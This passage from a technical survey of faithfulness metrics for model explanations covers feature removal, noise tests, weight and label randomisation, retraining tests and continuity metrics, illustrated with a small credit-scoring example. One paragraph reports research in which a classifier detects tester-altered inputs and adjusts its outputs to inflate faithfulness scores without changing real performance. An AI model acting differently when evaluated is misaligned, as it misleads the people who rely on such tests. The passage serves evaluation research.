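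If we remove two features at a time, the model's output falls by 0.51 for the two credit scores together, 0.02 for x1 with x3, and 0 for x2 with x3. The Shapley attribution now gets a correlation of 0.999 and the gradient 0.53. The tester has to choose how many features to remove at a time, and here that choice decides the result. For models with many features, Bhatt and colleagues sample the sets of features at random and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

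### Adding noise instead of removing features

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, leave every feature in place and add random noise to some of them. The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, is the average size of the change in the model's output when the noise falls on the k features that the explanation ranks highest:

PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x′) |, with noise on the top k features

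The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds the noise to all the other features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU.

One of their experiments used a logistic regression model and HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants with 23 features. The gradient had a PGI of 0.076, while SHAP's 0.045 was only slightly above the 0.039 of a random attribution. Small noise favours the gradient, just as the changes of 0.01 did in the two-score model. The gap between the gradient and SHAP is therefore good evidence that SHAP is a poor guide to the effects of small changes, but much weaker evidence that it misdescribes how the model reached its output.

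If the noise is too small, PGI may not distinguish a better attribution from a worse one. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) tests PGI on the input (2, 2) to a model that returns 1 if its first feature is above 0 and 0 otherwise. An attribution that favours the first feature is better than one that favours the second, because the model ignores the second. But the output changes only if the noise lowers the first feature by at least 2. With less noise, both attributions have a PGI of 0. The paper argues that a tester could choose the right amount of noise only by knowing beforehand which explanation to expect.

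### Why the tests can rank explanations in opposite orders

Measurement error cannot explain the reversals at A, because the formula is known and every calculation is exact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer another explanation. They break a test into three choices:

1. Which altered inputs does the tester compare with the original?
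2. What response from the model counts in the explanation's favour?
3. How does the tester combine the responses into one score?

They rebuilt eight criteria from these choices: infidelity, faithfulness correlation, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC, insertion, PGI and PGU. Each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. AOPC and comprehensiveness, for example, make the same second and third choices, which are to count a fall in the score as favourable and to take the average. They differ only in the altered inputs, since comprehensiveness removes one set of features and AOPC removes a growing series of sets.

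Shanklin and colleagues also proved that three of the criteria can contradict one another on a single input. Their example is a model with four on/off features. With all four on, the score is 20, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
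|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion has a different winner, marked in bold. The model is ordinary in that switching a feature on never lowers its score. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they happen with real models.

They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but we can only check the accuracy of a definite claim, and explanations often don't state one. The rationale "x1" could mean that A's rating depends on x1, which is barely true, since the rating falls by only 0.02 without it. It could also mean that x1 is enough to support the rating, which is true. An attribution is just as ambiguous. One person may read (1, 0, 0) as a prediction of how small changes to the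 inputs will affect the rating, and another as a division of credit among the inputs.

Other researchers try to identify the single best metric. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), a paper on heatmaps for image networks, built a dataset with a known answer and ranked metrics by how well they tracked it. The images showed simple shapes on crowded backgrounds unrelated to the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the right heatmap was presumably the shape itself. The widely used metric Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much confidence the model loses, did worst.

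They also found a more basic fault in Average Drop. A heatmap with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two contains almost no information, yet it scored about as well as real explanation methods on 1,000 ordinary photographs and four networks. A map of all ones would get the best possible score, because multiplying the image by it leaves the image unchanged.

A blank map isn't a good explanation under any sensible reading of faithfulness, so some metrics are worse than others whatever the purpose. That doesn't show that one metric is best for every purpose. The known answer in this experiment also depends on the choice to treat all of a shape's pixels as relevant, though a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. On a second dataset, which used the parts of cartoon birds to judge heatmaps, the metric that had done best on the shapes was statistically tied with another. Overall,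 Shanklin and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. Experiments with known answers can rule out bad tests, but they can't establish whether someone who asks about A's rating wants a forecast or a division of credit.

### Whether the use can settle the choice

If faithfulness alone is not enough to make an explanation good, considering the explanation's purpose might fill the gap. Shanklin and colleagues tested this idea on credit-denial notices. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the law requires something close to faithfulness, but it does not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons.

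Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this procedure ranks possible notices exactly as a form of faithfulness correlation would. The procedure therefore contains an implicit test of faithfulness, and they examined two of the choices built into that test.

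The first was the reference profile, and the purpose of the notice gives fairly clear guidance on it. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should show where the application fell short. Both purposes favour a reference that only just qualifies. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

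The second question was how to treat factors that act together, and the explanation's intended use did not clearly settle it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 of the 4 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either missed payments or inquiries would. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

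Crediting each factor with the effect of removing it alone would solve that case but fail where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. A's rating is similar because either score alone is nearly enough to support it, so removing them one at a time gives credits of only 0.02 and 0.

The use therefore determined one choice but left the other open. This is a single case, and Shanklin and colleagues left for later work the questions of what counts as a favourable response and how to combine responses. But lending has detailed rules and a clear purpose, so in less regulated settings the use will probably determine even less.

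### Choosing the replacement value

A tester who removes a feature has to replace it with a baseline value, and the choice of baseline can change the result. With a baseline of 0, removing the rationale "x1" lowers the rating by 0.02 out of a possible 0.51. With a baseline of 0.50 for both scores, removing x1 lowers the rating from 0.51 to 0.50, and so does removing everything, so the same rationale accounts for the whole possible fall.

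Bhatt and colleagues list three options for the baseline: an input for which the model's output is near zero, the average of the training data, and a value filled in by a generative model. Samek and colleagues used random pixel values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Yeh and colleagues allow several baselines at once, or one baseline with random noise added. Averaging over baselines makes the result depend less on any one value, but the tester still has to choose the range of baselines.

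### Redundant features

Features often carry the same information. When scattered pixels are removed from a photograph, the neighbouring pixels still show what was there. The model's score therefore hardly changes, even if the region is important. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares, as Samek and colleagues had done. Using squares also leaves far fewer combinations to try.

For the lender, the equivalent is to remove both credit scores together, and the fall is then 0.51 instead of 0.02. In an image, redundant pixels usually sit next to each other, so squares are a reasonable guess. In a table, nothing marks two columns as substitutes, and a tester who doesn't know the formula would have to search for them.

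### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

Removing features also creates off-distribution inputs. A photograph with grey squares in it, or a sentence without its verbs, is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may be handling an unfamiliar input badly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines this problem.

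The second lender, who averages the two scores, shows how much a test's result can depend on such inputs. Suppose that no real applicant's two scores differ by more than 0.05. The two lenders' ratings then never differ by more than 0.025 for a real applicant, and a model trained on real applicants could easily have learned either rule. But the comprehensiveness test for x1 sets A's first score to 0 and leaves the second at 0.49, a combination no real applicant has. The first lender's rating falls by 0.02, while the second lender's falls by 0.255, from 0.50 to 0.245.

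Whether that is a fault in the test depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. The test correctly detects that the two rules are different calculations. But if the explanation is meant to describe how the model treats actual applicants, the thirteenfold difference comes almost entirely from a case that will never arise. The problem is worse with a large network, because nothing in its training determined what it should do in such cases.

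The simplest precaution is to compare each explanation with a random one, since removing random words also leaves unnatural text. On e-SNLI, removing random words lowered the model's confidence by 0.081, while removing the words LIME selected lowered it by 0.437. This suggests that damage to the text explains only a small part of LIME's result. The control is imperfect because removing important words may leave the text more unnatural than removing random ones.

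A second repair fills the gaps more naturally. The ROAD metric, short for "Remove and Debias", replaces missing pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. It also runs the removal in both directions. For each fraction k of the pixels, it compares the score after removing the least important pixels with the score after removing the most important:

ROAD = average over k of [ f(x without the least important k) − f(x without the most important k) ]

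If removing any fifth of an image hurts the model equally, the two terms cancel. Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. All three of their uninformative maps scored low on ROAD, including the one that had scored well on Average Drop. This is an improvement, but their comparison can't show how much of it came from the more natural filling, because the two metrics differ in several other ways. ROAD also uses only the order of the pixels, so exaggerating small differences in a map doesn't change its score.

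A third option leaves the inputs unchanged. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a metric called AXE, which uses nearest-neighbour models to check whether the features an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's outputs. However, a feature can predict an output without causing it. If x3 were the applicant's income and closely followed the credit scores, it could score well on this test even though the lender never uses it.

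*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer can deliberately exploit a model's behavior on altered inputs, whereas the repairs above assume that any strange behavior is accidental. The paper adds to text classifiers an algorithm that detects whether the input is a normal text or one that a tester has cut up, and adjusts the output accordingly. On the dataset of clinical-trial articles, the comprehensiveness of one explanation method rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2. For random explanations, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65. A developer could thus get an excellent faithfulness score for meaningless explanations without changing how well the model performs on real texts. Few developers would go to that trouble, but the experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a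 model treats cut-up texts, which may have little to do with how it treats whole ones. Retraining the model on cut-up texts can make them familiar to it, but then the tester is no longer examining the original model.

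## Faithfulness tests that change the model

A tester can also leave the input alone and change the model. If an explanation describes what a model does, a very different model should usually get a different explanation. The lender's formula shows the idea once each feature has a weight:

f(x1, x2, x3) = max(w1 × x1, w2 × x2, w3 × x3), with weights (1, 1, 0)

Suppose a tester replaces the weights with the random numbers (0.3, 0.4, 0.9). The three products at A are then 0.153, 0.196 and 0.72, so x3 now sets the rating, and the gradient changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0.9). A method that returned the applicant's values, (0.51, 0.49, 0.80), would give the same explanation for both models, so it cannot be explaining either of them.

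### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the parameter randomisation test. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heatmap.) It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Work down through the layers in the same way until no learned weights remain.
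4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

They also ran a version that scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. To measure similarity, they compared the order in which two maps ranked the pixels, with and without the signs of the scores. They also used two measures of visual structure, including the structural similarity index (SSIM). They tested Inception v3, a large photo classifier that they scrambled in 17 stages, and several small networks that classified handwritten digits or clothing.

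Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient and the output of GradCAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

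For Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, and the pixel rankings stayed similar when the signs were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the network has learned, and the picture stays visible in the explanation. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about* (2018), arguing that the signs should be kept.

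### Shuffling the labels

The data randomisation test trains a second network on the same images with their labels shuffled. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images' content, the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they classified more than 95% of the training images correctly, although they did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared explanations from the two networks on the same test images. If a method's explanations of CT scans stayed the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not be describing how scans relate to diagnoses.

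The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM again changed substantially. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these two methods' maps of the memorising network for legitimate ones.

### Whether a failure condemns the method

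A heatmap can stay the same when the model changes and still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an untrained network may respond to a handwritten digit simply because the image contains nothing else. A trained network should respond to the digit too, so the two heatmaps can be alike and both correct.

To distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, researchers designed tasks in which only part of each image mattered. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and differed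 clearly from the maps for untrained ones.

This shows that Guided Backprop does not ignore the model entirely. But it still fails on ordinary photographs, where someone looking at its map can't tell whether the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They compared its results with those of a removal test, which replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly when the weights were scrambled, but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the removal test. Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also acknowledge that removal tests have faults. Their two mathematical arguments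 support the objection better than the removal test does.

One problem is with SSIM, which the test uses to compare heatmaps from before and after the model is scrambled. Two heatmaps of random noise have nothing in common, so noise gets an almost perfect score despite containing no information about the model. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and the test can't separate a gradient's response to the scrambling from the noise that was already there.

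The order of scrambling also matters. When a tester scrambles from the top, the lower layers stay trained until late in the test. If the output of those layers doesn't depend on a patch of grass, neither does the network's output, whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful explanation must still give the grass a low score. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence after scrambling. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the theorem in the paper implies that, under random weights, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one. In one network with connections that carry signals around a layer, scrambling that layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so there was little reason to expect the explanation to change.

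The lender's formula has the same problem on a small scale. If each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, x1 still sets A's rating about 22% of the time. With the weights (0.8, 0.3, 0.2), for example, the gradient is (0.8, 0, 0). This gradient is correct for the new model, but the test would count its similarity to (1, 0, 0) against the gradient method.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They conclude that testers should ask only whether scrambling has an effect, and should not prefer one passing method to another because its maps changed more. That seems right. The test can detect a method that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly. Suppose a method gave all the credit to the feature with the smallest weight. At A it would credit x3 under the lender's weights and x1 under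 (0.3, 0.4, 0.9). It passes because it depends entirely on the model, yet its explanation of the lender is as wrong as possible.

### Repairs and recent use

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs. The "smooth" version averages each explanation over many slightly altered copies of the input before comparing maps. This reduces the effect of noise, but it then tests a smoothed form of the method. The "efficient" version scrambles every layer at once, so the order of scrambling no longer matters. As the follow-up paper *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) describes, it uses entropy to measure the explanation's complexity before and after scrambling, instead of comparing the maps with each other. The explanation should become more disordered when the network is scrambled.

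Pure noise should no longer pass the efficient version, because it is just as complex before the scrambling as after. But a faithful explanation doesn't always become more complex either. When the lender's weights change to (0.3, 0.4, 0.9), the gradient's only non-zero entry correctly moves from x1 to x3, so its complexity stays the same. The assumption that complexity will rise is safer for an image network with thousands of pixels than for a small table of data.

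Researchers still use the original test, often with precautions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather and climate models, scrambles the weights with five different random seeds, so the result depends less on any one draw. It also compares each explanation with the input, which helps detect methods that mostly copy the input.

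The result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, compared the heatmaps built into one model before and after scrambling. Their rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of image patches overlapped by 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.963, which would suggest that almost nothing had changed. Smooth maps without negative values get a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

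Other researchers have used random weights to test automated scores of how interpretable a model's internal units are. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into units that people can try to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained language models and ones with random weights. In many settings, the units from the two kinds of model got similar automated scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead kept parts of the autoencoder random, and again the scores were nearly as good. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that the units reflect anything the model learned.

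### Removing features and retraining

Another family of tests changes both the input and the model. When a tester removes features, the model's performance may fall only because the altered inputs are unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by training a new model on the altered inputs, a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

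They computed an explanation for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained a network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, repeating the training five times for each condition. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall sharply, because the replaced pixels held the information that the network needs. The three datasets were ImageNet (general photographs), Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The table shows accuracy after replacing 90% of the pixels, so lower is better.

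| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
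| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both compute gradients for noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The random row also shows why retraining matters. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed from ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the modified images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the modified images were unlike those it was trained on.

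The drawback is that the retrained network is not the one the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That is reasonable, but accuracy can also stay high when the removed inputs were informative. Suppose again that no applicant's two credit scores differ by more than 0.05. The gradient attributes the rating to the higher score, so ROAR removes x1 for A and x2 for B. A retrained model can add 0.025 to the remaining score and come within 0.025 of every rating. ROAR would then find almost no loss of accuracy, even though it had removed the score that set each rating.

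The retrained model still does well here because the remaining score is nearly a copy of the missing one, and because the gap shows that the missing score was the higher of the two. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained image network can also use the positions of missing pixels as clues. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features are a problem and recommend testing several removal fractions, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. They also say that ROAR is unsuitable for simple rules such as "A or D" with redundant features, and the lender's maximum is much the same kind of rule.

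### Why ROAR's ranking is doubtful

Later studies suggest that the order in the table depends a lot on the shape and sign of the heatmaps. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, also found that ordinary methods did worse than random, and they attribute this to negative scores. For example, if pointed ears count towards "wolf" and against "husky", ROAR removes the ears from pictures of wolves, where their score is high, and leaves them in pictures of huskies, where it is negative. The retrained network can then recognise huskies by their ears. Hooker and colleagues had found that squaring the scores, so that signs don't affect the pixel ranking, brought the ordinary methods slightly above random. Negative scores therefore explain part of the result, but not the much larger success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

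Blur may explain some of the rest. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps without consulting the model or the image, so the blurring could not add any information about the model. It improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a version of ROAD, the metric that fills gaps with a noisy blend of their surroundings. Their other experiment used no explanations, so its result can't be due to blurring removing noise and making a ranking more accurate. On photographs of birds, removing half of each image as random single pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Solid patches destroy more information than scattered pixels, and Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues advise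 researchers to report how blurry the heatmaps are alongside any ROAR score.

A tester can also keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, in which case higher accuracy is better. When Hooker and colleagues tried this, the order of some methods reversed. With only the top 10% of pixels kept on ImageNet, accuracy was 70.38% for Integrated Gradients, 63.60% for random pixels and 63.25% for SmoothGrad-Squared. They preferred removal because it separated the methods more widely, but that is not much of an advantage if the separation is partly due to blur.

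Cai and colleagues prefer keeping pixels, and they retrain only the network's final layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original model intact. In their three small experiments, Integrated Gradients came first. They took this as a sign that the test worked, because there are theoretical reasons to expect that method to do well. This reasoning is partly circular, since a test is meant to check such expectations. But the test can still contradict them, as it did on SwinT, a larger network of a different design, where Integrated Gradients did no better than random.

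## Whether similar inputs get similar explanations

The gradient attributes A's rating entirely to the first score and B's entirely to the second, although the two applicants are nearly identical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that explanations are meaningful only if they are similar for similar inputs. A tester can measure this property, called continuity, by explaining an input, changing the input slightly and explaining it again. The result is harder to interpret, because sometimes the explanation should change.

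### Continuity and the Lipschitz condition

Let φ(x) be the attribution for an input x, and let ‖a − b‖ be the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Strictly, a method is continuous at x if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x has an attribution within ε of φ(x). This rules out jumps, but it doesn't limit how fast an explanation can change. A continuous method could still give A and B opposite explanations by moving all the credit smoothly from x1 to x2 as the gap between the two scores went from 0.001 to −0.001.

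The Lipschitz condition is stronger. It requires a fixed number L such that, for any two inputs,

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

The explanation then changes by at most L times as much as the input does. The method with the narrow band meets this condition with L = 1,000, so meeting it guarantees little unless L is small. Most continuity metrics estimate L or a similar quantity around one input at a time.

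The distance between inputs A and B is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028. The table compares the two attributions with a method that always credits the first score.

| Explanation | At A | At B | Distance moved | Relative to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.414 | 50 times |
| Shapley | (0.265, 0.245, 0) | (0.245, 0.265, 0) | 0.028 | 1 time |
| Always the first score | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

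The Shapley attribution meets the Lipschitz condition everywhere in this model, with L at about 1.14, but the gradient does not meet it for any L, because it jumps by the same amount however close the two inputs are.

### How the metrics differ

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's metric, local Lipschitz stability, searches the neighbours within a radius r of the input for the largest ratio:

local Lipschitz stability = max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

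The result depends heavily on the radius. The nearest input to A at which the two scores tie is about 0.014 away. Within a smaller radius the gradient never changes and gets a perfect score of 0, but a larger radius lets the search find a neighbour just past the tie, where the ratio is almost 100.

Testers usually estimate the maximum from random neighbours. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, follow Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's suggestion of 30 neighbours within a radius of 0.1. At A, 30 neighbours drawn evenly from that region would typically give an estimate of about 32 for the gradient, a third of the true maximum, because few of them land just past the tie.

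Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity, which drops the division:

max-sensitivity = max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

They point out that the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite for the gradients of common neural networks, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do. For an applicant with scores of 0.5001 and 0.4999, the gradient's Lipschitz ratio reaches 10,000, but its max-sensitivity is 1.41, the same as for A. However, max-sensitivity does not distinguish a sudden jump from a steady drift of the same size.

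Both metrics measure the worst case, so a few unusual neighbours can determine the score. Bhatt and colleagues use the average change instead. Within 0.1 of A, about 39% of neighbours lie past the tie, so the gradient's average change is about 0.56. An average is also easier to estimate from a random sample than a maximum is.

All three metrics depend on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by 10 would make a method look ten times less stable, though it would say the same thing about the model. A 2022 paper by Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore uses relative changes:

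relative input stability = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x′) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖ / max( ‖(x′ − x) / x‖, ε )

The inner divisions are feature by feature, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability replaces the change in the input with the change in the model's internal values, and relative output stability replaces it with the change in the model's output scores.

For the Shapley attribution, the step from A to B gives a relative input ratio of about 2 if we leave out x3. Including x3 would mean dividing by its attribution of zero, so the formula needs a further adjustment for features with zero attribution. The same step does much worse on relative output stability. The two ratings are equal, so the denominator is ε, and with ε = 0.001 the ratio is about 111.

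| Metric | Neighbours | Same prediction required? | What it compares | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz stability | Within a small radius | No | Change in explanation ÷ change in input | Worst |
| Max-sensitivity | Within a small radius | No | Change in explanation | Worst |
| Average sensitivity | From a chosen distribution | No | Change in explanation | Average |
| Relative input stability | Slightly altered copies | Yes | Relative change in explanation ÷ relative change in input | Worst |
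| Relative representation stability | Slightly altered copies | Yes | Relative change in explanation ÷ relative change in internal values | Worst |
| Relative output stability | Slightly altered copies | Yes | Relative change in explanation ÷ change in output scores | Worst |

For a classifier, "same prediction" means the same predicted class. When an explanation concerns a continuous number, a tester needs a tolerance instead. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) explained a model's uncertainty about its predictions. They drew 50 altered copies of each input and kept those whose estimated uncertainty was within 0.05 of the original input's.

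A neighbour can also be made by changing only one attribute of the input, such as gender or race, instead of picking a point in a ball around it. Subhash and colleagues describe tests of this kind, which can reveal a biased model if the explanation changes exactly when the model's treatment of the person changes.

### A fault in the method or a fact about the model

The gradient's jump between A and B is accurate. A small rise in the first score would raise A's rating and leave B's unchanged, and the reverse is true of the second score. Giving both applicants the same explanation would hide this difference.

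*ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test is whether the second feature is above a threshold near 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the model may use entirely different features. A correct explanation has to show that difference, so *ExSum* concludes that continuity generally conflicts with correctness. "Generally" seems too strong, since a model whose reasoning changes gradually creates no such conflict, but the example does show that a continuity metric can penalize a method for giving correct explanations.

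The main argument for continuity is that readers will apply one explanation to similar cases whether or not it holds there. *ExSum* accepts a version of this argument and treats continuity as part of how understandable an explanation is, because erratic behaviour makes it harder to find patterns that generalise. On this view, an abrupt change between the explanations of similar inputs can be accurate and still make them harder to understand.

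Yeh and colleagues point out that a metric that rewards continuity unconditionally gives its best score to an explanation that is the same for every input. According to Subhash and colleagues, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves thought that imposing the Lipschitz condition on every pair of inputs might be undesirable because it could reduce fidelity. There is also a proof that, for some models, no continuous attribution can always give useful advice on how to change the outcome.

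To tell whether an explanation changed because of the method or the model, one has to compare how much the explanation changed with how much the model did. Subhash and colleagues distinguish "model sensitivity", how much the output changes with the input, from "explanation sensitivity". If the model is very sensitive, a faithful explanation may have to be sensitive too. They are more interested in the case where the model is stable and the explanation is not. By that standard the gradient seems to be at fault at A, because the rating is exactly the same at B. But the score that set the rating did change, and the rating does not show it. Someone who compares only outputs can therefore attribute to the method a change that took place inside the model.

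Some discontinuity comes from the explanation methods. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) reports that methods that alter the input and methods that use gradients can be equivalent on average, but that those that alter the input give less consistent explanations in practice. Both explain the same model, so the model cannot be the source of this difference.

When Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's averaging to explanations of a handwritten-digit classifier, the gradient's max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23, and its infidelity fell too. If the gradient's changes between similar inputs had faithfully reflected the model, averaging them away should have increased infidelity. On a set of small colour photographs, however, smoothing left the max-sensitivity of one gradient-based explanation at 1.15.

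Smoothing makes the lender's explanations more continuous but less faithful. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each score changes the gradient at A from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.56, 0.44, 0). Between A and B, the explanation now moves 5.6 times as far as the input, instead of 50 times. But the smoothed gradient wrongly implies that a tiny rise in the second score would help A.

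Another response is to accept that some inputs lie near a boundary and explain them differently. Zhu and colleagues found that SHAP's explanations were less stable in regions where the classes overlap. For those cases they recommend counterfactual explanations, since an input with a different outcome is likely to be close by. Where the model has seen too little data, they recommend giving no explanation. A lender could also state the margin, as in "The first score set your rating, by 0.02." This is as faithful as the gradient, and A can see from it that the same may not hold for B.

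### Metrics that excuse the model's own changes

Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023) designed a metric, Local Surrogate Stability, that tries to penalise an explanation only for changes the model did not make. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, set out how it works. The tester treats each explanation as a straight-line forecast of the model's output near its own input:

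E_x(m) = f(x) + φ(x) · (m − x)

The tester then takes the point m halfway between two neighbouring inputs and checks whether their explanations forecast the same output there:

Local Surrogate Stability = max over x′ of | E_x(m) − E_x′(m) | / ‖x′ − x‖

Lower values of this metric are better. The point halfway between A and B has 0.50 on both scores. The gradient at A predicts that lowering the first score by 0.01 lowers the rating by the same amount, to 0.50. The gradient at B predicts the same for the second score, which also gives a rating of 0.50. The two explanations point to different features but predict the same rating, so the metric is 0 for this pair and does not penalize the gradient for the jump.

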